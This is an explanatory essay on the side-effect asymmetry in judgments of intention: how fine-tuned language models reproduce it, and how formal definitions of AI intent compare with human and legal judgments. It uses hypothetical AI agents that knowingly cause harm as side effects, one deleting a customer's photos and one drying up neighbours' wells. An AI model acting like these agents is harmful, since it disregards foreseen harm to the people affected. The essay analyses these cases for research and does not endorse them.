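Suppose a company asks a model to review the logs of an AI agent that cleared some disk space, knowing that this would delete a customer's photos. If the model shows the side-effect asymmetry, it would probably report that the agent deleted the photos intentionally. If the agent had instead foreseen that the clean-up would make the customer's computer faster, and it did, the same model would probably call the speed-up unintentional. These reports would mislead anyone who read them as a record of what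 the agent was aiming at.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which produces a *base model*. They then *fine-tune* it, often using people's ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of models from three families.

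Each model read 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rated from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. Each model rated every story 283 times, with some randomness in how it chose its answers. The table shows the average ratings and the gap between the harmful and helpful stories.

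| Model (billions of parameters) | Base: harm | Base: help | Base: gap | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Fine-tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (1) | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama (8) | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral (7) | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma (2) | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma (9) | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
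| Gemma (27) | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

For comparison, Raimondi and colleagues used an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the stories. The participants' ratings averaged 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15.

The base models show almost no asymmetry, while every fine-tuned model shows a clear one. But the fine-tuned models don't all resemble people. Llama (8), Mistral and Gemma (9) rate even the helpful side effects above the midpoint of 5, so they tend to rate any foreseen outcome as intentional. The largest Gemma model's gap is nearly twice the human one. All of these models are small and several generations old, so their ratings are a poor guide to those of the leading models of 2026.

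The small gaps in the base models are also ambiguous. A base model has not learned to answer questions, so its ratings may have little to do with the story. It could have learned the asymmetry from its training text even if its ratings don't show it. Researchers could check this by first giving the model example questions without moral content, along with sensible ratings, to show it how to use the scale.

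### Replacing one layer's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer receives a long list of numbers, called *activations*, from the layer before, changes them and passes them on. Raimondi and colleagues ran each story through the base and the fine-tuned version of a model. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, and ran the rest of the fine-tuned model's layers as usual. They repeated this for every layer.

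Replacement at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0 in Llama (8), from 1.67 to 0 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma (9). The researchers conclude that the asymmetry lies in a few middle-to-late layers and can be removed without retraining.

The first part of this conclusion is too strong. The replaced activations are the later layers' only input, so the patched model is in effect the base model up to that layer and the fine-tuned model from there on. The experiment therefore shows that the asymmetry depends on what fine-tuning changed in the earlier part of the model, but not that it is located in one layer. The gap would also be zero if the patched model gave every story the same rating.

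The researchers gave the patched models four general tests to check for damage. Average scores fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness dropped from 56% to 46%, close to the base model's 43%, while its score on a test of general knowledge rose from 53% to 59%, the same as the base model's. The replacement seems to have undone much of the fine-tuning along with the asymmetry.

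### The chairman story

Larger models had already shown the asymmetry. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, collected 100 responses to Knobe's chairman story from each of four models. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always answered that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and never that he helped it intentionally. Knobe's participants in the park were not unanimous about either version. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference between the two versions than the other models did.

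Simulated participants of this kind would reproduce the direction of the effect but not the disagreement among people. That is a serious loss here, because the less common answers are part of the evidence that "intentionally" has more than one sense.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, tested ten newer models, most of them smaller or cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 12 classic experiments. One was Knobe's study, with both the chairman and the lieutenant and the original numbers of participants. The researchers scored how likely it was that the models' answers and the human data supported the same conclusion about whether an effect exists:

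score = P(effect in people) × P(effect in models) + P(no effect in people) × P(no effect in models)

If the human data make an effect 99% probable and the models' answers make it 90% probable, the score is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.89. (The full version also penalizes effects in the wrong direction.)

The score averaged only about 0.40 over all models and experiments, but four of the models averaged 0.968 on the side-effect study, so they reproduced the asymmetry almost every time. The score doesn't depend on the size of an effect, so this result is compatible with the all-or-nothing answers that Almeida and colleagues found. The sizes of the models' effects matched the human ones poorly across the 12 experiments.

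Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models were just remembering a famous story. Rewording the side-effect stories lowered the score to 0.924, and replacing names of people, places and institutions with general descriptions lowered it to 0.916. When asked where the stories came from, DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source every time and GPT OSS 120b only 5% of the time, but both scored above 0.99.

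This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to identify the study to reproduce its result, but weaker evidence that it isn't relying on memory at all. A model may have learned the usual answer to the chairman story from hundreds of discussions of it, without being able to identify the study. The reworded versions also keep the plot, so they would still resemble those discussions.

### Dilemmas made from templates

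Stories that no one has discussed before are a better test. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) produced such stories from causal graphs. They specified whether a harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable or would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. GPT-4 then filled in the details, producing 50 scenarios with eight versions each.

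In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, but doing so would close it temporarily and disappoint the residents. In the inevitable version, the city would have closed the park for construction anyway. In the omission version, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't stop her.

The researchers used ten scenarios with mild harms, because severe harms can obscure other influences. They asked 100 people how permissible the conduct was and whether the agent intended the harm. The table shows the estimated differences in their ratings.

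| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means rather than side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Avoidable rather than inevitable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Action rather than omission | +0.08 | +0.03 |

People judged a harm less permissible and more intended when it was a means rather than a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect would suggest. These effects were small, and whether the harm was avoidable mattered more, even for judgments of intention. The counterfactual test doesn't predict this, because Noor's plan requires closing the park whatever the city does. Participants may have been judging something closer to whether she harmed the residents intentionally. The causal theory of "intentionally" would predict lower ratings when the park would close anyway, because her attitude then makes no difference to the closure. Participants judged actions slightly more permissible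 than omissions, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 also gave lower permissibility ratings and higher intention ratings when the harm was a means to an end or could have been avoided. Their permissibility ratings correlated with people's more strongly than their intention ratings did. When asked about intention, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating, which leaves little variation to compare with people's ratings.

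It is hard to tell what the models were responding to. The versions in which the harm is a means contain the words "as a means to", so a model could react to the phrase without working out the plan. The stories also raise the problem of closeness, since Noor needs the park to be closed but doesn't need anyone to be disappointed. GPT-4 had trouble telling means from side effects when it wrote the stories, so the researchers had to generate the two kinds separately.

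No one seems to have repeated this design with the leading models of 2026. The closest recent test is *CORDA* (2026), which instructs models to sacrifice one person to save five and checks whether they comply. They comply more readily when told to pull a lever than in the transplant case, where a surgeon would kill one patient for his organs. These cases differ in whether the death is a means of saving the five, but also in physical contact and in what we expect of doctors. Comparing the lever with the loop track would isolate the first difference much better.

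In the side-track case, all five frontier models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) called pulling the lever permissible, so that case alone is of little use here.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also reach the same verdict as people without making the same inference about the agent. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models matched people's verdicts but attributed different motives when they weren't asked about motives. People already tend to presume good intentions, as Levine and colleagues found with Hank, and the models apparently do so even more. The study examined the internals of only one model, which had 12 billion parameters.

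Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, looked for intention inside models more directly. In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, and the platoon leader picks the one he knows has workers inside. Two psychology experts rated how responsible and how blameworthy each person was on a four-level scale, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the experts agreed. The best of 32 models gave the same rating as the experts on 58% of those questions.

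The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a person in the story had acted deliberately. In the larger of the five models, the classifier was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For stories built from templates, they always tested it on a type of scenario it had not been trained on. When they shifted the activations in the direction the classifier associated with deliberate action, the models assigned more responsibility and blame.

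So these models contain information about deliberate action that carries over between situations and affects their judgments. But Yu and colleagues define intention as performing the action deliberately, whatever its outcome. The passer-by at the switch acts deliberately in both the side-track and loop cases, so the result does not show whether models distinguish means from side effects.

### Recall, imitation or a general rule

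A model could call the harm the chairman causes intentional for at least three reasons. It may have memorized the story and the usual answer. It may have learned from how people talk about wrongdoing to apply the word "intentionally" whenever someone knowingly does something bad. Or it may apply a general rule to any situation, such as comparing the agent's attitude with the one people expect.

To detect recall, researchers could keep nearly every word of the chairman story but have the vice-president leave out the harm, so that the chairman doesn't know about it. A model that relies on memory would still answer that he harmed the environment intentionally. Researchers can also compare a prompt that names a problem with one that only describes it. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) includes one prompt that begins "You know the Trolley Problem" and another that describes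 the situation without naming it. If the answers differ, the name is probably triggering a learned response.

It is harder to tell whether a model is imitating people's answers or applying a rule. The best test stories are those in which people's judgments of "bad" and "intentional" differ, such as the one in which most people say the chairman intentionally broke a Nazi law. Because that result is already published, researchers would need new stories and human answers collected after the model's training ended. The committee vote would also work well, because nobody in it does anything wrong. A model that has learned only how people talk about harm would be unlikely to reproduce the voting rule's effect on people's ratings, especially if the rule is unfamiliar.

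Fine-tuning could also produce the asymmetry by teaching models not to sound as if they excuse harm. In that case, a model should switch from "intentionally" to "knowingly" when that answer is available. People mostly do the same, so the switch alone wouldn't show that the model differs from them. A more informative test would let the model condemn the chairman first and then ask whether he acted intentionally. People who have already blamed him still say that he did, but a model that said so only to avoid excusing him would no longer need to.

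If a model matched people's judgments across many unfamiliar stories, it would have learned something that works as a rule, and calling it an imitator would no longer mean much. Researchers could then look for the rule using Yu and colleagues' method. They could find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to how much an agent cares about an outcome, shift the activations along it while the model reads about the committee, and see whether its ratings of "intentionally" change as the causal theory predicts.

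## Where do formal definitions of AI intent depart from human judgments?

A model that matches how people use "intentionally" can't reliably identify what an AI agent was aiming at, so computer scientists have written definitions of intent that don't depend on everyday usage. Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

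In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. If the insurance is worth 10 to him, the garage 4 and the car nothing, then starting the fire is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and doing nothing is worth 0.

- If he were going to get the insurance money anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, so he intends to get the money.
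- If the garage were going to burn down anyway, he would end up with the same 6 without lighting a match, so he also intends to burn it down, as his means.
- If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

Ward and colleagues' definition builds on the 2018 one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which also tests for intent by fixing an outcome and checking whether the agent would then be content with another action. They changed the earlier definition partly because it could imply that an agent intends something it can't influence, such as a video app's algorithm intending its user to fall asleep with the app running.

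### Six verdicts

We can apply the definition to cases where we already know roughly what people say. Suppose Knobe's chairman values the profit at 10 and the environment at 0. Starting the programme is then worth 10 to him, and not starting it is worth 0. If the profit were guaranteed either way, not starting would also be worth 10, but if the harm were guaranteed either way, not starting would still be worth 0. By the definition, he therefore intends the profit but not the harm. If the programme helps the environment instead, all the numbers stay the same, so he doesn't intend the help either.

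For the trolley cases, we can use the same values as before: 1 for each person who lives, −1 for each death and −0.05 for throwing the switch. Throwing the switch is worth 3.95 on both tracks. On the side track, if the one man were going to be hit anyway, leaving the switch alone would mean six deaths, worth −6. The passer-by would still throw the switch, so she doesn't intend to hit him. On the loop, if his body were going to stop the trolley anyway, leaving the switch alone would be worth 5 − 1 = 4. That is more than 3.95, so she would no longer throw the switch, which means she intends his body to stop the trolley.

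The verdict in the loop case depends on how we describe the outcome, which is the problem of closeness again. If we guaranteed only that the man is hit, a trolley on the main line would still kill the five, so the guarantee wouldn't help her. If we guaranteed only his death, the result would again be −6, so under the definition she doesn't intend him to die.

Whether the marksmen hit the target depends partly on chance, so the full definition guarantees a hit only in the circumstances where the agent's shot would have produced one. Suppose a hit adds 1 to the agent's utility and firing subtracts 0.01. Firing then has an expected utility of 0.94 for an expert who hits 95% of the time and 0.04 for a novice who hits 5% of the time. If the target were going to be hit without a shot in exactly the circumstances where their shots would have hit it, not firing would have an expected utility of 0.95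 for the expert and 0.05 for the novice. Both would then prefer not to fire, so by this definition both intend to hit the target.

The table shows these verdicts next to people's answers to two different questions. For the marksmen, the answers come from the similar stories about darts and coins.

| Outcome | Intended, under the definition? | Do people say the agent was aiming at it? | Do people say the agent did it intentionally? |
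|---|---|---|---|
| The chairman harms the environment | No | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| The chairman helps the environment | No | No | Mostly no |
| Side track: the trolley hits the man | No | Mostly no | Less than on the loop |
| Loop track: the man's body stops the trolley | Yes | Unclear | More than on the side track |
| The expert hits the target | Yes | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| The novice hits the target | Yes | Mostly yes | Mostly no |

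### Intended or intentional?

People judge the two chairmen differently, although the definition treats them alike. Most of this difference arises because people were asked whether each chairman acted intentionally. Ward and colleagues distinguish intentional action from their notion of intent, which concerns the reasons for which an agent acts. When Knobe asked whether harming the environment was the chairman's *intention*, most people said no, as the definition implies. The two notions are easy to confuse in Ward and colleagues' paper because its technical term for causing an intended outcome is "intentionally causes".

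Moral valence (whether an outcome is good or bad) also has some effect when people answer the same question as the definition. The clearest case is the man who presses random keys to detonate or defuse a bomb. People agreed that he intended to detonate it but were close to neutral about whether he intended to defuse it. Under the definition, he intends to succeed in both cases, for the same reason as the novice marksman. The definition therefore differs from people's judgments about defusing, at least in how it uses the word "intended". The story about the newspaper editor shows a much smaller difference, since the definition implies that he intends neither to create atheists nor to create believers.

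Ward and colleagues' definition fits people's judgments better than the 2015 influence-diagram test does when a harm would have happened anyway. In the study with the architect Noor, people saw less intention when the city was going to close the park whatever she did, which the 2015 test doesn't predict. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same whatever it did. So if Noor knows about the city's plans, she doesn't intend to cause the closure. This explains people's answers only when the closure is a means to her goal, because under the definition she never intends a side effect, even an avoidable one.

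### Luck and skill

People say that the novice was trying to hit the target but deny that he hit it intentionally. Only the second judgment seems to conflict with the definition, but whether he hit the target intentionally is a different question from whether he intended to hit it.

Leaving out the likelihood of success is deliberate. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) lists requirements for a definition that courts could use, one of which is that an agent can directly intend a result that is foreseeable but unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but kills his target, must count as having intended the death. Otherwise people could attempt unlikely crimes with impunity. Most people would presumably agree about the assassin, since they also say that Jake, the poor shot, killed his aunt intentionally. Luck makes them less willing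 to call an act intentional mainly when nothing bad happens.

The definition does rule out some lucky results. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine chooses the minefield at random, the spy didn't intentionally cause this, because it would have happened without the signal. They also discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so as far as he knew, he had no reason to hit him. The definition therefore implies that he didn't intend to kill his uncle in this way. People give much the same answer about Alice, who is on her way to buy a gun to kill Bob when she runs him over without recognizing him.

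### Yes or no, or somewhere in between

Under the definition, an agent either intends an outcome or doesn't. People usually answer on a scale, and their averages often fall near the middle. An average of 4 out of 7 conflicts with the definition if everyone thinks the outcome was half intended, but not if everyone is unsure or if half the participants say yes and half say no.

The sudden changes of verdict are harder to defend. Like the earlier tests, this one implies that the man who takes a job partly to annoy his brother intends the annoyance if it is worth 6 to him, but not if it is worth 4. Nobody seems to have tested whether people's judgments jump this way, but it would be surprising if they did.

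Some researchers have proposed measures that come in degrees. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, defines an "intention quotient" for agents that act under uncertainty, to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, go further and do without mental states altogether. They propose five measures of how an agent's actions relate to its surroundings and to its own past actions. One measures how far an agent resists distraction:

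resistance to a cue = log₂ (usual probability of the action / probability of the action given the cue)

Suppose a woman walking to work would keep walking with probability 0.8, but a $20 note on the ground lowers this to 0.2. If she walks past the note anyway, her resistance is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. The full measure sums these amounts for all the cues that made the action less likely.

This is a reasonable sign that she is committed to something, but it doesn't show what. Pandžić and colleagues say their measures are largely neutral about the content of an agent's goals. The measures therefore can't separate means from side effects, and the two chairmen would score the same if they behaved the same way. A participant who rates the chairman's intention from 1 to 7 is rating his intention to do a particular thing, so a high rating doesn't mean the same thing as a high score on these measures.

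### What oblique intent repairs

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses a case from English law that resembles the garage fire. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to him, a day's shopping is worth 1 and the deaths are worth −20. Bombing the plane is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. If the passengers were going to die anyway, going shopping would be worth 1 − 20 = −19 and bombing the plane would still be worth 80. He would still choose the bomb, so the deaths don't count as intended. Ashton shows that the 2015 and 2018 definitions lead to the same conclusion.

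Few people would accept that as a defence to murder, and the law doesn't either. In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he knew it. Ashton therefore adds oblique intent to both definitions. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if at least one of these probabilities is above a chosen threshold:

- the probability of the side effect, given the agent's action
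- the probability of the side effect, given that the agent achieves the intended outcome

The second condition is needed for unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably survive, but they are certain to die if the owner gets his money. Without this condition, the owner could escape the charge by using such a bomb.

Oblique intent gives the expected answer about the passengers, and also covers Alice's car and the harm done by the chairman. But neither probability depends on whether the side effect is good or bad, or on what the agent thinks of it. The chairman who knowingly helps the environment therefore obliquely intends to help it, but most people deny that he helps it intentionally. Ashton notices a milder version of the problem, in which the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping.

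An executive who finds the environmental harm unfortunate is just as certain of it as the indifferent chairman, so he also obliquely intends it, but most people say he did not cause it intentionally. Direct intent alone matches most people's judgments of whether the side effect was intentional in two of these three cases, and counting oblique intent as well lowers that to one.

On the side track, the passer-by knows that the man will die, so she obliquely intends his death, but she doesn't directly intend to hit him. A program can therefore distinguish the side track from the loop if it records the two kinds of intent separately, but not if it records only whether either kind was present.

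Oblique intent is workable in law because courts apply it only to results that the law forbids, not to benefits such as an improved environment. The law also has ways of excusing people. Ashton cites the case of a father who throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued that someone whose purpose is to avoid a result can't obliquely intend it. An engineer who copies only the probability condition into an AI system leaves out both the restriction to forbidden results and the excuses.

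Even a definition of direct intent can cover results that an agent merely foresees. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton allows an "implicit aim": an agent can directly intend a foreseeable result if it had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Taken literally, this means that both chairmen directly intend their side effects, and that a woman who drives to the supermarket directly intends the exhaust. Ashton defends the condition on the grounds that courts have to infer aims from actions. We don't need further evidence of the aim when someone fires a loaded gun at a person's head, but we would need it to conclude that the driver aimed to produce exhaust.

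### When nobody knows the agent's goals

All these verdicts assume that we know what the agent values. We usually don't know this for real AI systems, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when we fix that outcome in advance.

They apply this to programs that learned to play the video game CoinRun, in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one such program, it carried on to the end of the level, so it didn't intend to get the coin. A program that had trained with coins in many places changed course. A human observer could also use this evidence, but one who saw only the ordinary levels would naturally conclude that both programs wanted the coin and couldn't tell them apart.

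The test is less reliable with language models. When a user told GPT-4 about a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it said to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused to translate them when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The same reasoning would suggest that it had intended to teach the user how to make explosives.

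Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A person would probably consider such explanations too and weigh them by how plausible they were beforehand, as in inverse planning, but the behavioural test has no step for this. The problem lies in the evidence about GPT-4's beliefs and goals, so two people who agreed on the definition could still disagree about the translation. The same problem affects later work that uses the test, such as *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), which creates benchmarks for whether models have consistent intentions to be helpful and harmless.

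### Tests on lay people

Hardly anyone has checked these definitions against what ordinary people say about AI systems. Ashton, Matija Franklin and David Lagnado have tested a definition of intent for AI in a legal setting, but one project isn't enough to show how a definition performs across cases as different as those in the table. Ward and colleagues appeal to the common-sense notion of intent, but they support their definition with examples, proofs and GPT-4's replies, not with judgments from human participants.

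The 2015 formal definition has the most human data behind it, but the participants in those experiments judged a man at a switch. The human verdicts in the table also concern human agents, and Carro and Lagnado didn't ask whether the AI in their bank story intended the theft.

The wording of a story could also affect such tests. *Robots as Moral Agents*, a thesis on how people judge robots, found that how much intention people attribute to a robot can depend on whether its actions have good or bad consequences and on whether the description mentions mental states. When mentions of mental states were removed, the pattern was the reverse of the one in the side-effect stories, perhaps because participants then assumed the best about the robot. To test a definition, researchers have to tell participants what the AI system values and expects, since the definition depends on both. Telling them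 may itself change how much intention they attribute to the system.

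## Should formal definitions of AI intent follow human judgments?

Suppose an AI agent manages irrigation for a large farm. Pumping more groundwater has a cost of 1 and produces a bigger harvest, which the agent values at 10. The agent predicts that the pumping will almost certainly dry up the neighbours' wells, but it gives this no weight and goes ahead.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent doesn't intend to dry up the wells. If the wells were going to run dry regardless, pumping would still be worth 9 and not pumping 0, so the agent would pump anyway. But if people judge the agent as they judge Knobe's chairman, most will say that it dried up the wells intentionally. Anyone reporting the incident needs to know which answer to give.

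### Reasons to follow everyday usage

Some laws require proof of intent. Competition law often prohibits conduct meant to drive other companies out of business, and fraud usually involves an intention to deceive. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, point out that we cannot enforce such laws against an algorithm if we refuse to identify intent in it. They add that courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, have often left "intent" undefined because they trust jurors to share a concept of it. Jurors in a case about an AI system would presumably apply the same concept, whatever definition its engineers had used.

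Malle and Nelson argue that the law should use the ordinary concept of intention because people apply it reliably. If a judge teaches jurors a slightly different concept under the same name, the ordinary one will interfere with it. Verdicts will be less reliable, and the public will trust the courts less. Lawmakers who need a new concept should therefore give it a new name, as they did with "recklessness". Malle and Nelson reject the term "oblique intention" for this reason, since most people would be uncomfortable saying that a dentist intends the pain she knows a treatment will cause.

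The same argument applies to reports about AI systems. If the farm says that its agent "did not intentionally harm the neighbours", this may be true under a technical definition, but many readers will conclude that the agent didn't know about the wells.

However, this argument is about words. Most people deny that harming the environment was the chairman's intention, so a definition under which the agent didn't *intend* to dry up the wells fits ordinary usage quite well. It departs from usage only when someone restates the result as "the agent did not do it intentionally".

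Malle and Nelson also discuss an English case in which Mrs Hyam set fire to another woman's house and killed the woman's two daughters. Hyam said she had only wanted to frighten the woman. Of 20 groups of students who discussed a version of the case, 16 concluded that she hadn't killed the girls intentionally. But she also said she had never thought that anyone could die, so the case offers little evidence of how people would judge an agent that was almost certain of the harm.

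### Reasons not to

Suppose the neighbours have damp cellars instead of wells, and the agent predicts that its pumping will dry them out. It has the same goal and makes the same choice for the same reason, but people would probably say that it did not dry out the cellars intentionally. A measure of what the agent is aiming at should give the same result in both cases. If the authorities limit how much the farm can pump, an agent that wants water for its crops will look for another source, whether the neighbours have wells or damp cellars.

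Hindriks, a philosopher, made a similar objection to Pettit and Knobe, based on an intuition about intentional action that Cova calls the *frame-of-mind condition*. People who share this intuition but judge the wells and the cellars differently may be breaking a rule they accept.

People may also apply the ordinary concept less reliably than Malle and Nelson suggest. When participants answered yes or no to whether each of the 20 behaviours in Malle and Knobe's first study was intentional, they largely agreed on 13. For each of the other seven, between 27% and 63% said yes. Malle and Nelson reply that people can share a concept and still disagree when the evidence is ambiguous.

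That reply doesn't cover a newer finding. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) reports five studies in which people acted as jurors. Participants were less likely to say that someone had caused harm "knowingly" if they could say "recklessly" instead, even when they were given legal definitions of the terms. The effect also appeared when the instructions mentioned "recklessly" but participants couldn't apply it to the defendant. A definition that copied this usage would have to take into account which other terms participants had seen. The studies didn't test "intentionally", but people also rarely choose that word when "knowingly" is available.

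Basing definitions on experts' judgments instead of the public's may not avoid the asymmetry. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) gave both versions of the chairman story to 36 French judges. Of these, 86% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 11% said that he helped it intentionally. In all, 78% of the judges answered the two versions differently, compared with about a third of the participants in Nichols and Ulatowski's study. So neither legal training nor comparing the two cases removes the asymmetry.

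Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde also told 32 other judges about a mayor who builds a road and doesn't care what it does to the environment. The judges rated how intentionally he harmed the environment on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 3.33 when the work only disturbed some animals for a while, and 5.18 when the animals died. This effect of severity is harder to defend than the original asymmetry, because it would mean that whether I broke a vase intentionally depends partly on how much the vase was worth.

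Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suspected that some people saw no harm in the milder version. They found a similar difference among 80 German law students (4.20 against 4.95), but it was no longer statistically significant once they excluded five students who said the environment hadn't been harmed. The difference remained among 80 people without legal training. The researchers then wrote four new stories in which even the milder outcome was clearly harmful, and severity made no detectable difference in either group. But participants rated the two outcomes as almost equally severe (5.4 against 5.7 for the law students, on a scale from 1 to 7), so this was a weak test. It remains unclear whether people's judgments of intentional action depend on how bad a harm is.

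Finally, someone who wants to follow human judgments has to choose between judgments about humans and judgments about machines. People often blame machines less than humans for the same conduct. But Ashton and Franklin mention their own experiments, in which people ascribed intent to algorithms in nearly the same way as to humans. If this finding holds up, the choice matters more for blame than for intent.

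### What the explanation of the asymmetry would change

Whether a value-free definition is *wrong* about the wells depends on why people call harmful side effects intentional.

If norms are part of the concept of intentional action, as Pettit and Knobe think, a value-free definition describes something else. It could still be a good definition of what an agent aims at, but it should have a different name.

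If norms only provide evidence about the agent's mind, as Uttich and Lombrozo argue, we can leave them out of the definition as long as we have better evidence. We already know that the irrigation agent gives the wells no weight, so we learn nothing more about its mind from the broken norm.

If a wish to blame distorts people's judgments of intention, a formal definition that departs from those judgments corrects the distortion. Researchers could also try to remove the distortion first and then follow the corrected judgments. Malle and Nelson suggest letting people express their anger before they judge intention, or having one group judge intention and another judge blame. They tried the second method in a very small study of 14 people, using a story about a man who hits a target but then misses 200 times. People who judged blame gave him a higher rating if the target was a horse instead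 of a bull's-eye (4.4 against 1.6), but people who judged how intentional the hit was gave similar ratings for both targets (2.4 against 2.3). Letting people express their anger first doesn't seem to work for the chairman, since people who have already blamed him still say that he harmed the environment intentionally.

Another explanation, which *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) supports with four experiments, is that people take a question about intentional *helping* literally, but not one about intentional *harming*. If so, the asymmetry arises because people are answering different questions, so it is a poor guide to the concept of intentional action.

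These explanations matter for what we call a measure and how we explain it to jurors or the public, but much less for predicting what the agent will do next. Even if norms turn out to be part of the concept of intentional action, the authorities still need to know whether the agent's goal is the water or the wells.

### Different definitions for different purposes

Cano Córdoba notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention in AI, and that one well-known textbook calls the search for one the road to hell. The lack of agreement is less of a problem if people need definitions for different purposes.

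Direct intent is the natural choice for predicting an agent's behaviour, because we need to know its aims. It isn't enough for training, because an agent penalized only for harm it intends can go on drying up wells as a side effect. Developers also need to penalize harm that the agent foresees. If they penalized foreseen benefits as well, the agent would also avoid helpful side effects, such as drying out cellars. The training rule therefore has to treat good and bad outcomes differently, even though the measures of aim and foresight treat them the same.

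*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts Ward and colleagues' definition to a third purpose, judging how people design AI systems. Under this version, an outcome is intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. This is a sensible way to judge a developer, but the intent it identifies can differ from the agent's own aims, because an agent may find a means that nobody designed it to use.

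For *liability*, Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never simply described what is in someone's mind. Courts enforce a contract that one side says it signed as a joke, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. The law should therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular legal rule. They propose five factors:

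- how far the system chooses its own actions and means
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is and how vulnerable the people in it are

A system could meet the threshold for intent in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, but not in criminal law. Either way, responsibility stays with people, such as the developer or the company using the system.

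Gervais and Nay tested the second factor by asking an AI agent to build a small web server while they caused problems such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. This is good evidence that it was pursuing its assigned task, but it doesn't show which effects of its work were means and which were side effects.

The other factors have even less to do with what an agent aims at. Making a system harder to explain strengthens the case for treating its conduct as intentional, even if its goals stay the same. That may be a reasonable way to stop companies from using opaque systems to avoid responsibility, but a judgment of intent reached this way doesn't show what the system aims at.

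*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test for another purpose, deciding how much oversight a system needs. Evaluators score the system's behaviour from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria: purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions without being told to), temporal commitment (sticking to a plan over time) and coherence. The average places the system at one of five levels, from 0 to 4. For example, a system that drafts contracts and revises them without being asked might average about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, so a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses.

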